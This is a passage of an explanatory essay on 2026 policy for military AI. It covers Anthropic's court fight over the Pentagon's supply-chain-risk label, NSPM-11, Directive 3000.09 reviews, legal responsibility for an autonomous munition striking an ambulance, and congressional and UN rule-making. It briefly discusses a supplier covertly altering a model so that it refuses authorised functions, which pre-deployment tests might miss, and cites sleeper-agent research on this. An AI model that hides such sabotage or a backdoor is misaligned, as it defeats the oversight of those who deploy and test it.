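Because the statutes differ, the California victory does not let Anthropic back into Pentagon systems. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

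Less is public about what other suppliers accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. Amodei runs a direct competitor, so he is not a neutral source on the contract. If the Pentagon applied Hegseth's January order as written, its newer AI contracts all permit any lawful use, whatever technical safeguards come with them.

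### The military's case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's practical argument is that commanders cannot plan around a tool that someone else might withdraw. Michael warned in his memo justifying the designation that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer in combat cannot wait for the company to answer such a call.

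Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a broader version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a mission-critical system leaves the military uncertain about what it can do. There is also a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that political power may shift to AI companies as governments come to depend on them for critical operations.

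The California court found little evidence for the most alarming of these claims. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government had no evidence to the contrary. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company. Judge Lin also found the government's conduct inconsistent. The government had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and later discussed using the company's newest model.

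The D.C. majority raised a concern that remains even if Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic could do this in the next model it delivers, and tests before deployment might miss it, as the sleeper-agent experiments suggest. But the same is true of every supplier, so the argument against Anthropic in particular depends on whether its open refusal made secret sabotage more likely. That inference is weak, because a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

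A better reason for concern is that a supplier could withhold its next model, and the government has an ordinary remedy for that. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing that the government could simply decline to buy a model it distrusted. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

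### The case for supplier limits

Anthropic's main argument for its limit on autonomous weapons was technical. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from knowing how its models fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. This is persuasive, because a manufacturer that knows its bolts will fail under a certain load should say so, and may refuse to sell them for that use. But the argument supports the limit only until the technology improves, and someone other than the manufacturer should be able to check whether it has.

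The argument about surveillance is different, because Claude might be too effective at it. Anthropic held that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to use Claude only lawfully gives little protection if the law permits a kind of surveillance only because nobody thought it feasible.

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the limits would have restricted it little in practice, although doing so would still have given a company a say over future military choices. The Pentagon's intentions can change with the next secretary or the next war, which is as much a reason for Anthropic to want the limits in writing as for the Pentagon to resist them.

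Supplier limits are nonetheless a poor defence against a government that intends to abuse the model. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. The Pentagon can also buy from a company with no limits, as it did. And a company can drop its own limits whenever its owners or finances change. Supplier limits are more useful as a public warning. Anthropic's refusal started a national argument over two contract terms. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the D.C. ruling would let the government punish firms for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If that is right, the next company with doubts may not voice them.

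### The clause on supplier interference

NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It directs agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year.

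Much of this is ordinary good engineering. If the manufacturer could switch off the munitions remotely, an enemy who broke into its network could too. A secret update that stopped the nominating program from listing vehicles near buildings would be dangerous even if the manufacturer meant well, because an officer who saw an empty list would assume there were no vehicles on the road.

The clause applies less clearly to contractual limits like Anthropic's. A contract term forbids a use but does not give the company any "capability" to prevent it, except by going to court or ending the contract. On a narrow reading, Claude already met the requirement, since Anthropic could not interfere with the deployed models. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as requiring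 agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions only disabling, degrading and modifying, and leaves out "prevent use of", the phrase most likely to cover contract limits.

Trained refusals are another gap. Suppose a company tells the Pentagon before delivery that its model will not help select human targets without an officer's approval. The company has not secretly modified the model, but it has still restricted how the military can use it. The Pentagon could reject the model or treat the refusal as a known limitation, like a drone's inability to fly in heavy rain. Contracts should at least require companies to disclose such refusals, because officers need to know about them before a battle.

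The clause protects the military from its suppliers but doesn't protect anyone from a harmful order. NSPM-11 relies on commanders for that protection, and they remain accountable for keeping AI use within the Constitution and the law. It also bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, calls the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, is more favourable and sees more continuity than change from President Biden's policy. But he adds that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts whether people trust this White House to do so.

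### Who may draw the line

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. Nguyen lists four candidates: the company, the executive branch through its own reading of "lawful", the courts and Congress.

Companies know the most about how their models fail, but they are unelected, and their rules bind only their own products. The executive branch can act fastest and is accountable to voters, but it would be setting limits on itself. For example, the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its own policy on autonomous weapons. A contract for "any lawful use" therefore lets the Pentagon, as the buyer, set many of the limits on such weapons.

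Courts can overrule both, but they usually act after the event and answer only the question before them. In Anthropic's case, two courts spent most of 2026 considering how far the government may go in excluding a company that refuses its demands. They did not have to decide whether Claude is fit for autonomous weapons or whether mass surveillance with AI is lawful.

Nguyen thinks the authority belongs with Congress, which can write the disputed prohibition on surveillance into law. A statute would bind every supplier and every future secretary, and would automatically narrow any contract that permits "all lawful uses". The Pentagon could then keep its principle that companies should not veto lawful operations, and elected representatives would address Anthropic's concern about gaps in the law.

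The proposal is weaker on weapons. Nguyen would have Congress write the revised autonomy rules into law after the Pentagon issues them. This would make the rules harder to change, but the Pentagon would still draft the rules that restrain it. Congress could instead hold its own hearings first. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings after the memorandum appeared. A refusal rule protecting the ambulances at the river needs neither hearings nor new legislation, because it can copy the law of war, which already protects them. Legislation is most needed where existing law does not address the issue, as Anthropic says is the case for surveillance with AI.

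## Assigning responsibility and approving the system

A munition designed not to fire on a red cross can still destroy an ambulance if mud covers the cross. Suppose one destroys the converted ambulance at the river this way, five minutes after jamming cuts the link, and kills three people. The officer who launched it stayed within all of the brigade's limits and could not see what it was attacking.

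Whoever approves an autonomous weapon has good reason to decide beforehand who will be responsible for its strikes, because people take more care over decisions they expect to answer for.

### Intent in the law of war

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against medical vehicles that carry the protective emblem. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, prosecutors must prove both intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The officer meant to hit enemy armour and did not know that the vehicle was an ambulance, so on these facts nobody in the brigade is guilty of this crime.

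Unintended killings can also go unprosecuted when no autonomous weapon is involved. In October 2015 an American gunship crew fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after US forces mistook it for a Taliban-held building. The Pentagon concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 service members and prosecuted none.

Lawyers disagree about whether knowingly accepting a risk counts as intent. ICC judges have mostly read "will occur" as near certainty, which excludes someone who foresaw only a possibility. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which worked under a different statute, took a broader view in 2003 when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. In the river example, the choice between these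 readings matters only in the middle case.

| What the officer knew before launch | If the law requires near certainty | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No report of converted ambulances | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| About one matching vehicle in 20 is an ambulance | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty, if the risk was unreasonable |
| The next column contains only ambulances | Guilty | Guilty |

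In the middle case, the risk accumulates over a campaign. If one matching vehicle in 20 is an ambulance, two strikes in one outage carry about a 10 percent chance of hitting at least one ambulance. After 30 such outages and 60 strikes, the chance is 95 percent, and the expected number of ambulances hit is three. Each day's officer runs a modest risk, but the general who approved the practice can be almost certain that some officer's munition will hit an ambulance. A prosecutor would still struggle to convict the general, who could argue that expecting a few mistakes is different from directing attacks at ambulances. Artillery commanders in a long war can also predict that some of their shells will hit ambulances.

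The main argument for including recklessness is that, under a standard based on knowledge, a commander who never reads the trial results has a better defence than one who does. The main argument against it is that every attack carries some risk to protected people, and the law already deals with this by requiring feasible precautions and forbidding excessive harm. Recklessness would be a workable standard if courts limited it to risks that no reasonable commander would take. It might be easier to apply to autonomous weapons than to rifles, because trials produce a written estimate of the risk and a record of who received it.

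### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The best-known moral version of this problem is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. Sparrow argues that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death. He imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender, and considers three candidates for the blame.

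Sparrow considers three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people: the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers may have warned the buyer that this would sometimes happen, and the more the machine learns and chooses for itself, the less they determine what it does. The commander knew the machine might go wrong, much as an artillery officer knows that shells can miss. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the commander for its choice. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that if none of the three can fairly take the blame, using the weapon is unethical.

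The usual reply is that people made every decision that led to the strike. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that what looks like the machine's decision is the product of earlier human ones. The Pentagon takes a similar position. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by the Washington news site NOTUS, an official says that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

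This reply works well against Sparrow's argument in the river case, because a munition that compares vehicles with a profile has no reasons of its own. But the reply shows only that people contributed to the strike, and each of them may have acted reasonably on what they knew. The staff wrote the profile before the enemy began converting vehicles. Testers recorded that the munition missed muddy emblems, but their report stayed at the test range. The scouts saw a converted ambulance that morning but did not know how the munitions identified targets. There is a gap in responsibility here because the relevant knowledge was divided among these people, which is how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition fails.

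The brigade can close this gap, unlike Sparrow's, by requiring testers to send known weaknesses to the launching officer and requiring the officer to sign for them along with the scouts' latest report. If a munition then hits an ambulance, either someone failed to pass on what they knew or the officer launched knowing the risk.

Placing all the responsibility on the operator would be easier, but it would be worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. An officer who took all the blame for a defect the contractor had hidden would be a clear example, and the contractor would have little reason to fix the next defect.

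Even if everyone shares what they know and takes sensible precautions, the munition might still hit an ambulance that nobody could have foreseen. Perhaps nobody then deserves blame, as when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake. Sparrow could answer that we can at least question a soldier about the choice. That difference is real, but it seems too small to make it unethical to use a weapon that makes fewer such mistakes than soldiers do.

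### Commanders and states

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The Rome Statute applies it to commanders who knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes and who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. However, the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. At the river, the officer committed no crime and the munition cannot commit one, so the commander is not guilty under the doctrine.

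Some lawyers would extend the doctrine to machines. A commander would then be liable for launching a munition that the commander should have known was likely to hit ambulances, regardless of anyone's intent. This would close much of the gap, but it would also make carelessness a war crime, a label that most lawyers reserve for worse conduct. Armies can already punish carelessness under their own military law, such as for dereliction of duty, though the Kunduz case suggests that they often choose lighter penalties.

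A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes compensation if they break the law of war, even if no individual had a guilty mind. The brigade's government would be responsible if, for example, its forces could have checked the crossing for ambulances but did not. If they took every feasible precaution, the government could argue that it broke no rule. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposes making states pay compensation for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even when no individual committed a crime.

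State responsibility is hard to enforce. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot it down and without admitting liability. The payment compensated the families, but it came from taxpayers and did not penalize anyone who had designed the displays or given the order. Compensation therefore works best alongside a duty on particular people, such as the signed warning above.

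### Legal review of a new weapon

States can prevent some wrongful strikes by refusing to buy the weapons that would carry them out. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a legal review before the department buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

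A lawyer reviewing the river munitions would ask whether crews can aim them at military targets and limit their effects. The answer depends heavily on where crews use them. The munitions might be lawful over an empty plain but unlawful at a crossing full of ambulances, and a lawyer who looked only for some lawful use would approve them. It would be more useful to attach conditions to the approval, such as a ban on letting the munitions select targets while out of contact where the enemy uses converted ambulances. Those conditions would have to reach the officer, unlike the test report, which stayed at the range.

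### The Pentagon's senior review

American autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The river munitions would need both approvals because they can select targets on their own in one mode. It is easy to identify what evidence about the munitions would answer the reviewers' main questions.

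| What the officials must verify | Stage | Evidence that would help at the river |
|---|---|---|
| The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Development | The officer can set the area, duration and profile, and knows what happens when the link drops |
| The weapon stays within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions | Development | Trials in which it breaks off after ten minutes without contact, even with false position signals |
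| Its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Development | Trials with converted ambulances, surrendering crews and refugees |
| Tests cover realistic conditions, including enemy action | Fielding | Results in smoke and mud, with decoys and jamming |
| Engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour | Fielding | The time from a scout's report of converted vehicles to a tested update |
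| Someone monitors changes in its surroundings, data and use | Fielding | A named office that receives such reports |

The last two questions address the ambulance strike most directly. The munition did what its designers intended, but the enemy's vehicles changed after it was fielded. A review that ended at fielding would miss this, so the Department of Defense also requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. It does not define "substantially". One converted ambulance probably would not qualify, but a general practice of converting them might.

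The directive sets no maximum failure rate either. It calls for reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" and adds that this does not mean avoiding risk by never firing. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Suppose the officials expected the Army's munitions to encounter 500 marked ambulances a year and would accept an average of one wrong strike. The failure rate could then be at most 0.2 percent, and showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 1,500 independent trials without a failure. Stating a maximum rate would let outsiders see how much risk the officials had accepted.

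Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The first is a semi-autonomous weapon that is not meant to select targets on its own in any mode. The second and third are supervised defences that attack objects rather than people, one protecting crewed ships and manned bases and the other protecting drones and other uncrewed craft on deployment. The fourth is a weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer. Commanders may not modify an exempt weapon or use it outside these limits without approval. If the brigade had bought its munitions as semi-autonomous weapons and a technician had then set them to select targets during outages, the brigade would have broken this rule even before launching one.

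The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only that review, so the requirements for testing and legal review still apply. However, the directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts or require the Pentagon to publish it. Under NSPM-11, agencies that keep a contract with a barred supplier must report the exception within 30 days, and the exception expires within a year. The same reporting deadline and time limit would suit weapons waivers.

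The directive bans no category of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. The revision added a flowchart, a working group and paragraphs on ethical principles, but another Breaking Defense article found no major new limits. KBIA's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials admitted that AI weapons projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

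### The overdue update

NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires officials to review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle and considers annual review a sound idea for a technology that changes so quickly.

The Pentagon had not published an updated directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have finished a version without releasing it, since the White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum. Until an update appears, the 2023 text is the best guide to American policy. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the new version will keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", or whether it will treat software that chooses targets as a weapon, as CSIS proposed.

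Pentagon statements are a poor substitute. The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and the senior review exists because some weapons select targets on their own. An update that required a person in the loop for every strike would be a large change and would rule out the river munitions' fallback mode.

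The memorandum's orders on testing could matter as much as its new definitions. By 3 October the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI. Agencies will publish these methods only "where appropriate". Standard methods would help a brigade compare munitions from two suppliers, because a 1 percent failure rate means little unless both munitions were tested under the same conditions, such as with the same smoke and ambulances present. The White House also wants a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

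The Pentagon has been more definite about expanding its forces. According to Vincent, it plans to name a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the organisers expect the defense secretary to delegate existing authorities instead. The command could start work under the 2023 rules or under new ones that few outsiders have examined.

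Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for crashes and misfires, which endanger the crews themselves. Soldiers have less personal interest in whether a munition recognises an enemy surrender. Horowitz also saw an opening for Congress to codify the human role in decisions to use force.

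### The bill in Congress

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed, in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, to write the existing review process into law and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee also endorsed autonomous weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the most detailed account.

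The committee's bill goes beyond the directive in several ways. Autonomous weapons would need:

- supervision by a human operator, with monitoring data
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. AI would not be allowed to make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it could still help choose nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned that use.

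NOTUS objects that the bill does not specify what human judgement would involve. The listed features answer part of that objection, but they do not settle the river case. If supervision has to be continuous, the munitions could not select targets during an outage. If a preset ten-minute limit counts as a way to end an attack, little would change. Congress should choose between these readings, because otherwise the Pentagon's lawyers will. The rule on records is also hard to apply in practice, because a munition that dives on its target destroys its own log and cannot send a copy while the link is down. The brigade could have another drone nearby store the data, or accept that the most important record will sometimes be missing.

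The repository could be the most useful of these proposals. Each brigade sees only its own mistakes, but a report in the repository that one unit's munitions had hit a converted ambulance would warn every other unit using the same software. The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the department's own budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

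Senator Mark Kelly added the provision on ultimate human responsibility. It would mostly give legal force to a directive that already allows weapons to select targets alone, with senior approval, and its main effect would be to stop the Pentagon from weakening that process by itself. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, therefore overstate its effect when they write that it would effectively override NSPM-11 by preventing the removal of humans from the kill chain, although a statute would prevail over a presidential memorandum. The provision also doesn't name who bears the ultimate responsibility, so at the river it could be the officer, the brigade commander or the officials who approved the munition. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against it partly because of its $1.15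 trillion cost.

The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two versions. Their announcement does not mention the June rules on autonomous weapons, so those rules are best read as what the Senate committee wanted, not as settled law. The House copy of the negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), does include a section on standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. Defense against drones is one of the less disputed uses of these weapons, because the targets are machines and the crews have little time to respond.

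### The UN talks

International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have made less progress, mainly because its 128 member states decide by consensus and any one of them can block an agreement. The convention's expert group agreed in September 2026 on language about "control and human judgment", which some states read as allowing a weapon to operate out of contact. The review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the group's work.

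According to JURIST, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "international instrument". States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the decision as a significant step after more than a decade of talks. It commits states to producing a text, but those that oppose a treaty gave up very little, because they can still insist on a voluntary framework in 2028.

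| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms to a treaty that bans weapons |
| Russia | Holds that existing law already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections |
| China | Has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but only on a narrow class of weapons |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Led the push for a binding protocol |

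China's position depends on how it defines a "lethal autonomous weapon". In a 2018 working paper, it reserved the term for a system that, among other things, acts without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, and develops beyond what its users expect. The river munitions stop after ten minutes and don't learn, so they would almost certainly fall outside this definition. A ban on this narrow class would do little to constrain China, because few armies would want a weapon they cannot stop.

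Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but JURIST describes the same states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The supporters do not share a single standard for human involvement. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Australia was not among them. Britain's defence ministry uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", while NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. If the brigade at the river were part of a coalition, its allies might operate the same munition under different rules.

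Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, have been more lopsided. A resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, with Russia voting against and China abstaining. Another passed by 166 to 3 a year later. The United States voted for both but opposed the next one in late 2025. The resolutions called for reports and consultations and did not restrict any weapon. The votes are a good measure of how isolated the opponents are, but a much weaker guide to what would happen in a treaty negotiation, because a state can vote for consultations without accepting any limits on its own weapons.

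Supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves without waiting for consensus, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, probably not including the largest producers of autonomous weapons, but it might still discourage others from using them. But the landmine precedent has weakened recently because five European states, including Finland and Poland, have left that treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued ahead of the conference that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed, though a treaty without Russia would not directly protect civilians in a place like Zaporizhzhia.

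### The danger each rule addresses

These rules differ partly because they address different concerns. None covers every view of risk set out at the start, and several would not have affected the ambulance strike.

| Rule | What it treats as the main danger | Effect on the ambulance strike |
|---|---|---|
| War crimes law | Harmful orders | None, because nobody meant to hit an ambulance |
| State responsibility | Missing responsibility | Compensation, if the brigade neglected a feasible precaution |
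| Directive 3000.09 | Delegation triggers the review, which then looks for mismatch with intent and enemy interference | Prevents it only if someone monitors changes in enemy vehicles |
| NSPM-11 | Unreliable systems, and suppliers or enemies who can disable them | Better tests might have revealed the weakness |
| Senate committee's rules | Weak human checking and missing responsibility | Prevents it if supervision must be continuous |
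| Ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Delegation | None |
| Binding treaty, as its supporters want it | Delegation | Depends on whether control before launch is enough |

The directive uses autonomy to decide which weapons need the closest review, and this leaves a gap. If an officer had approved the same ambulance as a target from a blurred image, the munition would have counted as semi-autonomous and needed no senior review, but the three people in the vehicle would still have died. Software that only recommends targets gets even less scrutiny, although the school in Minab was on a list that people had approved. The Pentagon could fix this without changing its definitions by also requiring senior review for any system, autonomous or not, whose plausible errors could kill many people before anyone noticed.

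None of the rules in the table covers how another government would interpret the strike. Before the munition is fielded, reviewers could also ask whether it keeps enough evidence to show a neighbouring state that a strike was an accident. The records that the Senate committee wants for investigators would serve that purpose too, if the government were willing to share them within hours.
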